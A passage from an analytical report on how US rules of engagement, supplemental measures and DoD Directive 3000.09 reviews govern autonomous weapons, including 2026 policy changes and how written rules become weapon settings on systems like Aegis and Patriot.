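The spare numbers were empty in 2005, so a measure on autonomy there would have to be a later, classified addition. The redacted numbers probably don't include an express measure on autonomous weapons, because the instruction is so old. But ships already had guns that could fire on incoming missiles automatically, and the 200s include a section on air defense. A measure there could regulate autonomy without using the word, for example by setting when a crew may leave such a gun in automatic mode. Combatant commanders can also issue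 rules for their own regions, and the Secretary can put a condition in the orders for a single operation.

No autonomy measure is publicly visible, though one may exist. This uncertainty matters because Directive 3000.09 requires users of autonomous weapons to follow the applicable ROE. To find out what those are, an officer has to check the classified list, the regional rules and the messages for the mission, none of which an outsider can check.

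CISAC's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, a post from a Stanford University research center, proposes using ROE to regulate military AI, and particularly to keep it under human control. It argues that ROE are specific and concrete but still flexible. The Secretary could use a spare number to add a measure without rewriting the instruction, which supports the proposal. The disadvantage is that messages containing supplemental measures must be classified at least Confidential, so the public could not read the resulting rule or find out when a later Secretary dropped it.

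### How a staff works out which rules it needs

Enclosure J fits the writing of ROE into the normal steps of military planning. Suppose a joint task force, assembled from several services for one mission, has orders to keep weapons from reaching a country at war by sea. Its ships could stop and board merchant vessels, or they could follow the vessels and report where they go. Only the Secretary may approve interception at sea within the Pentagon. The staff would proceed as follows:

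1. Mission analysis. The staff reads the SROE, the combatant commander's rules for the region and the measures that higher headquarters have already approved for the mission. It looks for further limits in US and international law, the laws of host countries, allies' rules and UN resolutions. It considers what the force will need in each phase, from before the conflict until after it. A review team within the command checks the resulting rules before anyone submits them.
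2. Planning guidance. The staff compares the commander's guidance with the limits it found in the higher headquarters' documents and makes sure that the two are consistent.
3. Warning orders. The headquarters uses these early orders to tell units to prepare, and adds instructions on developing ROE. The staff also contacts its counterparts at higher, lower and neighboring headquarters, so that they can all plan at the same time.
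4. Developing courses of action. The staff works out the rules each option would require. Boarding ships would require the Secretary's approval, while following them might require nothing new.
5. Analyzing courses of action. The staff plays the options through in a wargame. It looks for powers that a higher headquarters normally keeps and would have to delegate, and for the rules needed at each decision point, such as when a vessel refuses to stop.
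6. Comparing courses of action. The staff considers what would happen to each option if superiors did not authorize the measures as requested. If boarding is the whole plan, a refusal would end it.
7. Commander's estimate. The commander recommends an option, and the staff identifies the rules for it that need approval from the President or the Secretary.
8. Operations order. The staff prepares and submits its requests for measures, normally in messages separate from the order. It writes an ROE appendix to the order, which may include measures already approved, and plans how to get the rules to the units.
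9. Request and authorization. Commanders request the measures they need and authorize those within their own power.
10. ROE control. The staff makes sure that the whole force is using the latest ROE message, catalogs requests and approvals, monitors training, and changes the rules as conditions change.

The sixth step is a useful safeguard, because planners who have already chosen an option tend to assume that they will get permission for it. A weakness of the sequence is that the staff discovers in the fifth step that it needs a reserved power but does not formally request it until the eighth. This delay hardly matters in a slow planning cycle, but in a crisis the Secretary's office may have time to consider the request only because the staff contacted higher headquarters in the third step.

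The Army lawyers expect any ROE planning cell the headquarters sets up for this work to draw on all sections of the command. Under their description, a commander could add someone who knows how a weapon's software behaves.

The lawyer often has to write the request. The Army lawyers warn that the lawyer cannot do this alone, since the operations staff knows what the mission requires. Lawyers also usually brief the commander on the current rules, at least early in an operation, so they are likely to notice when a planned action needs a measure that nobody has requested.

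### Sending a request up the chain

A commander at any level may request a supplemental measure. The request goes from one headquarters to the next until it reaches someone authorized to approve it. If that person is the Secretary, the combatant commander submits the request through the Chairman. Any headquarters on the way may refuse it, so a battalion's request can fail before it reaches the Secretary.

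The Army lawyers' advice to drafters is mostly about avoiding such refusals. Senior officials have already thought hard about the basic rules, so there are relatively few good reasons to request a measure that the President or the Secretary must approve. The request should explain what has changed, for example that the unit has a mission earlier planners could not have foreseen. It should also follow the standard format, because a badly formatted message suggests to reviewers that the command does not understand the process.

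The lawyers also advise keeping in close touch with colleagues at higher headquarters, who may find that existing rules already give the unit the power it wants. But if a headquarters returns a request as unnecessary, the unit acts under an interpretation of the existing rules, and there may be no issued measure for a later reviewer to find.

The instruction provides no numbered measures for the SRUF, the rules for most land missions inside the United States. A combatant commander who wants additional rules must identify the plan or order they belong to, explain why a particular course of action needs them, and get the Secretary's approval. Unit commanders may still tighten the approved rules themselves.

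### Reading the sample messages

Enclosure I ends with three sample messages. Two are authorizations from US Southern Command to a task force in Honduras about the invented conflict between Purple and Yellow. The third is a request from a task force called Romeo to US Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon has since closed. All three use the same six numbered paragraphs, but the release shows no headings for them, so the purposes in the second column are inferred from the contents.

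| Paragraph | Apparent purpose | Authorization Serial One | Request Serial One | Authorization Serial Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Situation and national policy | "Alpha": both sides are US allies, and both should stop | Not applicable | "Bravo": the fighting has died down, but a third country, Orange, may restart it |
| 2 | Military policy | Stay neutral and offer only humanitarian aid | Not applicable | Stay neutral and watch Orange's forces |
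| 3 | Measures added or requested | 340, for US merchant ships only; 257, at 50 nautical miles | 110, riot control agents | 249A, keep Orange's combatants in sight; 288, warn off its intruders |
| 4 | Measures canceled | Not applicable | Not applicable | 257 |
| 5 | Earlier measures that continue | Not applicable | Not applicable | 340 |
| 6 | Explanation in plain language | Warn US merchant ships away and stay 50 miles off both coasts | High crime in the area threatens personnel and facilities | The 50-mile limit no longer applies, but ships should still warn merchant ships |

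Two pieces of evidence support the reading of paragraphs 4 and 5. Authorization Serial Two explains in its closing remarks that US forces no longer have to stay 50 miles away but should continue to divert US merchant ships, which matches the cancellation of 257 and the continuation of 340. Enclosure P, which gives the message format for the SRUF, labels its paragraph 4 "Canceled measures" and its paragraph 5 "Previous measures remaining in force". The two formats could differ, but this seems unlikely.

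The position of a number in the message can therefore reverse its meaning. Paragraph 4 of the later authorization cancels measure 257, but it repeats the number along with an instruction to remain more than 50 miles offshore. Someone searching the message for that number could mistake this for a current order. Software that extracts measures from such messages could make the same mistake unless its designers account for which paragraph each measure appears in.

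A measure is often a template that the approving commander fills in. Measure 257 requires a distance and a list of coasts, and measure 340 applies here only to US merchant ships. The public text of measure 023 has a blank for restrictions. An order that cites only a measure's number may therefore leave out the most important part of the rule.

A message's "to" line names the command that must act on it or decide on the request, while the "info" lines name those who get a copy. In all three samples, the info lines include the Secretary, the Chairman, the service chiefs, other combatant commands and several defense agencies. The Secretary's name on an authorization therefore does not mean that the Secretary approved it. In the samples from Southern Command, the authority comes from the commander who sent the message. Each message also lists a mid-ranking operations officer as the point of contact.

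Each command assigns serial numbers to its own messages, numbering requests and approvals separately. In the instruction's example, a combatant commander answers one unit's Request Serial One with Approval Serial Five, and another unit's Request Serial Three with Approval Serial Six. Because "Serial Three" alone is ambiguous, a reviewer needs to know which command sent the message and whether it was a request or an approval, and should look for the reference that links the request to its approval.

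The latest authorization may also not show whether an earlier measure still applies, if the drafter forgot to list that measure as canceled or continuing. The catalog of requests and approvals that Enclosure J calls for would help to resolve this if someone keeps it up to date.

### Getting the rules to the people who use them

Commanders add to the ROE as they pass them down. The combatant commander receives the measures that the President or the Secretary approved, adds others and sends the combined rules to the task force. The task force commander adds more before sending them to the units. A single message to a ship's captain may therefore contain rules from three or four levels of command.

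For air operations, the commander of the air component issues separate special instructions, usually called SPINS, which typically contain supplemental measures and other ROE guidance. Under the instruction, planners must consult the SPINS that apply to each air mission. For an uncrewed aircraft, the SPINS may be a better guide to the current rules than the original authorization message.

The Army lawyers advise drafters to leave safety steps for particular weapons out of the ROE, along with tactics such as the lines and points that coordinate units' movements. Those belong in the coordinating instructions or in a unit's standard procedures. This keeps ROE short enough for soldiers to remember, but it could scatter the limits on an autonomous weapon across several documents. One staff might treat the boundary of the weapon's search area as a rule of engagement, while another might treat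 it as a tactical control measure. A reviewer who read only the ROE would miss the limit in the second case.

Individual troops usually get the rules on a pocket card, an unclassified summary written in short sentences with one idea each. It typically lists the forces declared hostile, the people and property troops may protect with deadly force, and the rules for detention. The lawyers stress that the card is a memory aid and cannot replace training, since nobody will read it during a firefight. When the rules change, the lawyers suggest printing the new card in a different color and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card. If an operation has several phases with known rules, they recommend a single card covering all the phases.

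### Where the process can fail

The most obvious risk is that part of the force uses an outdated serial. The Army lawyers warn that ROE can change quickly in the first days of an operation, and they advise lawyers to go back through the message traffic for anything they missed. They offer this as a precaution and cite no incident. A ship that missed Serial Two in the sample would stay 50 miles offshore needlessly, but missing a new restriction could lead it to attack something its commander had just put off limits.

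Autonomous weapons make this problem harder. A sailor with an old card may hear about the change from a shipmate, but a weapon on board keeps its old settings until somebody changes them, and one that has already launched may be out of contact. A staff controlling ROE for such weapons would have to track which serial each weapon's settings reflect, and the 2005 procedure does not provide for that.

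A superior may also approve a measure that never reaches the unit. Under the samples, the receiving command must acknowledge the message, but this confirms only that the task force headquarters has it, and the headquarters must still distribute it to ships, aircraft and allied units, possibly after translation. A unit that does not receive a permissive measure cannot use the power it asked for, but one that does not receive a restriction keeps the broad freedom of the standing rules and may be less cautious than the superior intended.

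Enclosure J calls for a timely and efficient process for changing the rules, but the released text gives no deadline for an answer. While waiting for an answer, a commander must do without a reserved measure, except as self-defense allows. If nobody has reserved a weapon, however, the commander may use it while superiors are still discussing whether to restrict it.

Finally, a plain-language card can lose a condition. The Army lawyers want cards to avoid qualified language, though they accept that some qualifications are necessary and suggest putting each in its own sentence. Secrecy adds to the pressure to leave conditions out, because the card is unclassified and the message it is based on is at least Confidential. A card for the Marines in Fallujah that dropped the exception for contrary evidence would have been shorter and easier to remember, but it would have let them shoot some armed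 people the orders protected. An experienced Marine might have remembered the exception from training, but an engineer who programmed a weapon from such a card would leave it out.

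## Clearing the weapon itself for use

Directive 3000.09 governs whether the military may have an autonomous weapon, and the people who decide that do not write the ROE. Unless an exemption applies, the Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve the weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. Neither the Secretary of Defense nor the President has to sign.

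### The two reviews

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

In a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start detailed engineering. Smaller programs reach that stage after a preliminary design review. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use by any route, including prototyping. A unit can therefore try out a prototype in an exercise without the second review, but it needs that review before taking the prototype into combat.

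| Subject | What reviewers verify before development | What reviewers verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have confirmed this |
| Time and place | The weapon will finish an engagement within the limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
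| Bystanders | The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | The safeguards are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including against enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behavior |
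| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The second review mostly requires evidence of what the first accepted as a plan. Risk to bystanders is an exception, because reviewers must check specifically how the weapon's targeting logic treats non-targets only in the first review, before development, when the software may be far from finished. The legal review before fielding should address many of the same issues, but it is not an engineering check.

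A working group supports the reviewers. It includes officials from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices. The Joint Staff's members come from its directorates for plans, communications and force structure, and from the Chairman's legal counsel. The operations directorate, J-3, which maintains the standing ROE, is not listed as a member. The Chairman's lawyers know the ROE well and may make up for its absence, but nobody in the group is assigned to compare the weapon with the rules it will operate under.

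The item on AI principles may be hard to enforce. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The finding concerns AI projects in general and does not show that any weapon passed a senior review improperly.

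### Which weapons skip the senior review

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people).
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
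4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which would include a jammer that disables drones.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing, legal review and acquisition approval. Pentagon acquisition guidance is supposed to require each program to document why it is exempt. Mines, cyber weapons and unguided munitions fall outside the directive altogether.

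The exemption for uncrewed vessels is broader in one respect than the one for crewed ships, because the attack need not be time-critical or part of a saturation attack. But it does not cover weapons that target people, so a drone boat that fires on boarders by itself would need senior approval before a navy captain could consider whether the ROE allow it to shoot.

Exemption also depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. An automatic gun that protects a staffed base from a swarm of explosive drones is exempt if an operator can stop it. If the same gun is meant to fire automatically at a single slow drone that may only be filming, the exemption is doubtful because there may be no attack to intercept.

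Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an autonomous weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover without specific senior approval. A commander who wanted to use a base's defensive gun in automatic mode against trucks across a border would need that approval even if the ROE, including the permissive default in the standing rules, already allowed attacks on the trucks.

### Waivers and the record so far

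The directive allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Only the Vice Chairman or one of the three under secretaries may request one, so a combatant commander who wants a waiver must first persuade one of those officials. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate requirements for testing, legal review and compliance with ROE still apply.

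Little information about the process is public. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. The outlet inferred that either no program had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Program managers may also have avoided proposing such weapons. A former official whose office rewrote the directive wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. As Lawfare explains, the directive only determines which weapons need extra review and neither bans nor permits any particular kind.

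The review record remained unclear after the 2023 revision. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review or would do so. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

### Whether the 2023 text still applies

As of March 2026, the directive had last been revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that.

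It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum did not suspend the directive, so the 2023 text should remain in force until a replacement takes effect. A new edition could change the reviewers, the exemptions or the waiver, so it is worth checking the Pentagon's directives website before trying to clear a weapon.

The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer reviews, but also for rigorous testing and for AI that respects the chain of command. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. He added that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to provoke such an incident and get US forces expelled from an ally's bases. His questions included how the new text would prevent this and whether the Pentagon had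 briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That earlier order covers what companies may refuse in a contract. It did not change the directive, and it does not exempt a weapon containing their software from review.

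### The dispute over definitions

Much of the debate about the update concerns what should count as an autonomous weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* observes that the Pentagon, the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and critics of these weapons all use variations of the same definition. But Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on these issues at the Pentagon, complain in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people use the same terms for a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and for a robot that decides whom to kill. They attribute the Pentagon's public break with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 partly to a difference in meaning between the company's term "fully autonomous weapons" and the directive's "autonomous weapon systems".

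Horowitz and Kahn would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. This describes the weapons better, since a sentry gun and a drone that searches for targets for hours can both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But a program manager needs a yes-or-no answer to know whether to submit a weapon for review.

The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that the Pentagon's categories are imprecise because many weapons fit several of them, depending on the mode they are in. Its example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. The directive handles this reasonably well at the review stage by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. The objection matters more after an attack, when investigators need to know which mode the crew was using.

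*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes a more ambitious proposal. It would treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon in its own right, even when a separate drone or missile delivers the explosive. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish targeting software from weapons because people decide whether to act on its recommendations.

The disagreement is about how much those people decide. Suppose a program proposes forty targets and an operator accepts them all in two minutes. Under the directive, the operator has selected the targets, so the missiles that hit them are semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The directive does not specify how long the operator must look or what the operator must know. The CSIS proposal would close this gap, but without careful limits it could also require three busy senior Pentagon officials to review a great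 deal of ordinary military software.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more modest update. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* took a similar position before the 2023 revision, but criticized the Pentagon for never defining newer terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems". The 2023 glossary does not define that term either.

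### What the review settles and what the commander decides

The directive does not list the decisions it leaves to commanders, but its rule on modified weapons shows roughly which ones they are. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An approval therefore covers a weapon only for certain uses under certain conditions. Combatant commanders must stay within those limits, because they have to use the weapon consistently with its design, testing, operator training and approval.

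In a hypothetical case, reviewers approve a drone for attacking armored vehicles in open country after accepting its recognition software, test results and crew training. Within the law of war and the ROE, the commander, not the reviewers, then decides whether, when and where to use it, for how long, and against which army's vehicles. The commander also decides how much risk to a nearby farm is acceptable for that mission. The weapon only has to be able to keep to the time and area the commander intends, and staff enter many of the actual settings after fielding.

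Sending the drone into a city would change the environment, probably enough to require a new review. A village is harder to classify because the directive doesn't define "substantially". The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if the military service or agency responsible for the weapon asks.

Software updates raise a similar problem. The reviewers want proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to fix bad behavior. But every update must go through appropriate testing, and a substantial change to the algorithms also requires two new senior reviews. An engineer who retrains a drone to recognize a new tank may therefore create an unapproved weapon without meaning to.

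Before the weapon is fielded, the reviewers also verify that crews can use it in accordance with ROE that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable", which includes rules that do not exist yet. They can do this for the standing rules, but the rules for a war three years later may be impossible to predict. If those rules depend on a distinction that the drone cannot make, such as whether a tank's crew is trying to surrender, the drone's approval does not make the attack permissible. The commander has to notice the problem and either keep the drone on the ground or restrict its use so that the problem cannot arise.

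The ROE affect what counts as a malfunction. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent. Suppose the drone hits the right tank but kills two farm workers, and the mission's ROE forbade any strike likely to harm civilians. The strike could be an unintended engagement even though the law of war might have allowed it. It could count as a success under looser ROE.

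Whether a strike counts as an error depends on what the commander intended, so testers cannot produce one error rate that holds for every mission. This definition also gives an advantage to commanders with vague intentions. If the order is to destroy every vehicle in the valley, it is hard to show that the drone struck something the commander did not intend.

### How much human judgment is enough

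The best-known sentence in the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This cannot mean that a person must approve every shot, although people often read it that way. The directive describes how to get autonomous weapons cleared, and a weapon that needed approval for every shot would not be autonomous under the directive.

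Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces a 2024 Congressional Research Service primer that gives the official reading of "human judgment". The term means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

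Defenders of this reading can point out that it keeps people responsible. Users must take appropriate care as well as follow the ROE, and the Pentagon's AI principles make personnel answerable for how they use AI. A fixed rule would also be hard to write. One that required approval of each shot would rule out the automatic mode of guns that have protected ships for decades.

Critics object that the standard sets no minimum level of human judgment. An officer who chooses a target type, an area and a six-hour window has exercised some judgment, but the text gives no way to tell whether it was enough. The word "allow" weakens the standard further, because designers can provide for human judgment that a hurried crew never uses. The Senate's draft defense bill would write a human-judgment requirement into law, but as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out, it does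 not specify what that judgment would look like either.

The flexible standard is defensible as an instruction to reviewers, who can decide what is appropriate for a particular weapon after seeing its test results. It is much less useful to anyone checking their work, because the directive does not require reviewers to publish the level they judged appropriate. Without knowing that level, an outsider cannot say whether a commander later fell short of it.

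### Faster fielding in 2026

Hegseth reorganized the management of uncrewed weapons in a memo of 29 June 2026, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (the Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). The new portfolio manager directs the development, purchase and fielding of small and medium drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons and the software for autonomy and swarms. Some larger programs, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, remain outside the manager's portfolio, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager*.

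The manager decides when a weapon is ready for mass production, sets safety certification standards and can halt fielding. These powers do not cover the operational use of forces, so the manager has no say over ROE. The memo does not mention Directive 3000.09 or cancel the senior reviews, so a drone judged ready for mass production still needs the three signatures before it can be fielded.

The memo changes the incentives around the reviews. The manager's job is to field weapons quickly, and the manager reports to the Deputy Secretary, who can waive the reviews. The Deputy Secretary also chairs the executive board that will advise the manager. The board's named members include the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for research and acquisition, who are all reviewers. The Under Secretary for Policy, who receives the requests for review and is the official best placed to slow a weapon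 down, is not named and so has no guaranteed seat. The Policy office remains the lead on policy and has to coordinate with the manager on anything about uncrewed systems. None of this proves that the reviews have become weaker.

Two memos on counter-drone weapons add to the pressure. In the first, dated 28 September and made public in October, Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo also ordered a single approval process for software on military networks, to cut the wait from months to days or weeks. The second, a corrected version dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task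 force.

The corrected version also dropped a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the help of a deputy general counsel. The change is probably less alarming than it looks. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a footnote, the correction removes references to that lawyer, and that completed legal reviews still go to the General Counsel's office by another route. The Pentagon did not explain the change.

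Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. Their main safeguards are the ordinary safety, legal and software checks, which Hegseth wants done faster. Delay does real harm when drones are flying over US bases. But an official who refuses a request now has to report the risk of refusing, which could discourage justified refusals as well as lazy ones.

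Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It was still taking shape in December, when an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If it becomes a combatant command, its head will have the same duties under the directive as any other combatant commander, including getting senior approval before using an exempt weapon in a new way.

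## Turning written rules into weapon settings

Once a commander has a cleared weapon and a set of ROE, someone has to turn the rules into engagement settings, the values in the weapon's software that limit its attacks. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the released text of the 2005 instruction assigns that job to anyone, and several people probably share it.

### From two sentences to seven settings

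The ROE for an armed drone might read: "You may attack enemy tanks west of the river until dawn. Be reasonably certain of your target, and do not attack if civilians are nearby." A helicopter crew could follow these rules, but software would need at least seven values to apply them.

| Setting | Possible value | Who could choose it | Public evidence of who does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class | Three models of tank | The contractor and program office decide what the software can recognize, and the commander picks from that | Designers, in the Patriot case described below |
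| Area | A shape on a map, west of the river | The commander, with a mission planner drawing it | The directive requires the area to match what the commander and operator intend |
| Time window | 22:00 to 05:40 | The commander or planner | The same requirement |
| Identification threshold | A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 | The contractor, program office, commander or operator | Almost none |
| Number of attacks | One per flight, six in total | The commander or planner, up to what the drone carries | None |
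| Abort conditions | A person within 100 meters, or an operator's command | Engineers build the options, and the commander or planner chooses among them | The directive requires some of these but does not say who sets the values |
| Lost communications | Fly home after two minutes | Engineers build the options, and the commander or planner chooses among them | None |

In most of these rows, the commander chooses from options that engineers created. If the contractor trained the software to recognize three models of tank, the commander cannot select a fourth. An operator cannot raise the confidence level the drone requires before it fires unless the control screen has a setting for it.

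The public evidence is weakest for the identification threshold. Under the Department of Defense directive, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. A senior civilian may therefore set a floor, but the directive does not specify who chooses the value above it. Its definition of "failure" also allows for some mistakes, since unintended engagements need only be reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The definition does not specify who decides what is acceptable.

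An enemy can trigger the setting for lost communications by jamming the link. Jamming then defeats a drone that is set to fly home, while a drone set to carry on acts on decisions that nobody can now correct. *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)* discusses "last mile targeting", in which software guides a weapon that has lost its operator through the final part of an attack. This is easier to justify when the operator chose the target before the link failed. The 2012 edition of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 edition dropped that sentence, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the limit. For an autonomous weapon, the only relevant provision is the stop-or-ask rule described earlier, and the weapon cannot ask its operator without a link.

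### Rules that translate and rules that need judgment

Boundaries, times and numbers convert well into weapon settings because software can check them against a map, a clock or a counter. But a tank may be on the west bank when the drone fires and on the bridge when the missile arrives, or jamming may give the drone a false position. A planner can allow for both by drawing the area smaller than the ROE permit.

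"Enemy tank" is harder to turn into a setting. Software can learn to recognize the shape of a T-72, but both Russia and Ukraine have used that tank, so its shape does not show which side it belongs to. If only the enemy has tanks in the area, a planner can treat every tank as an enemy tank, but someone has to keep checking that this assumption still holds.

Hostile intent is even harder to turn into a setting. Air defense systems mostly avoid this problem by measuring movement. *Warfare (2026)*, a short overview of autonomous weapons, describes how Israel's Iron Dome detects an object by radar, then uses features such as direction and speed to decide whether it is a viable target. This works for rockets because few harmless objects move like them. No similar measurement can distinguish a driver who intends to ram a checkpoint from one whose brakes have failed.

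The law of war also has a proportionality rule for attacks, separate from the one for self-defense. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage can change by the hour, since destroying a tank that is leading an assault is worth more than destroying the same tank while it waits for a new engine. A commander can give the software a substitute for this judgment, such as canceling the attack if the camera shows anyone within 100 meters of the target.

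Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may erode if armed forces let probabilistic outputs replace the qualitative judgments that the law requires. The warning is most persuasive when armed forces use a number to permit attacks. A limit of zero visible civilians only forbids attacks, including some lawful ones, although it does not protect people indoors. A limit of five would be much worse, because it could allow an attack that kills five civilians to destroy a tank that cannot move, and those deaths might be excessive. The commander therefore still has to judge proportionality for the mission as a whole, and can use numbers only as additional limits.

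The commander can make that judgment only if they can predict roughly what the weapon will do. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm peace research institute, says a central legal concern about autonomous weapons is whether users can reasonably foresee and control their effects. Limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time window helps users do this more than any instruction about intent would.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

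Air defense units have long used a simple setting for aircraft that nobody has identified. It is called the weapons control status, and it has three levels:

- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defense or on a formal order. The Navy calls this "weapons safe".

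An air defense commander sets the weapons control status, sometimes with one level for aircraft and another for missiles. The ROE apply at every level, but the burden of proof changes. An unidentified aircraft is a possible target under weapons free but not under weapons tight. Lecture slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list weapons control next to the defense condition and attack warnings on the crew's status panel.

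The three levels are easy to code. The word "identified" is harder, because the status does not specify what evidence makes a radar track friendly or hostile. Crews may also fire in self-defense under weapons hold, the strictest status, so it will not prevent them from firing if software wrongly reports that a missile is coming straight at them.

### How Aegis crews write conditions in advance

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, connects their radar to their missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Phalanx, Patriot and Harpy-class munitions among weapons that can attack on their own under defined conditions.

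On Aegis, the crew can set many of those conditions itself by loading "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules unrelated to the published military doctrine discussed later. The "if" part might describe any track that has not identified itself as friendly, is within a set distance, and is flying below a set altitude and above a set speed. The "then" part determines how much the system does by itself. The system may alert an operator, prepare a shot and wait for approval, or fire unless someone stops it. A crew can prepare different statements for a quiet strait and for open war and switch between them.

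The captain normally approves the statements, so the person responsible for the ship's self-defense also controls the settings. This is probably the best existing model for autonomous weapons. A captain who activates a statement can cancel it a minute later. But the values in the statements are secret, and outsiders cannot tell how far fleet commanders dictate them. Captains are also limited to the measurements that the designers made available.

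Keeping a person in charge of each shot does not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the captain of the Vincennes, a ship with the Aegis combat system, approved the shot that brought down an Iranian airliner. Aegis data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew believed it was diving toward them.

### The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system. In semi-automatic mode it does not fire until an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of mistakes was acceptable in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.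 The guidance changed after crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, warned in a 1992 paper against relying on automatic mode.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

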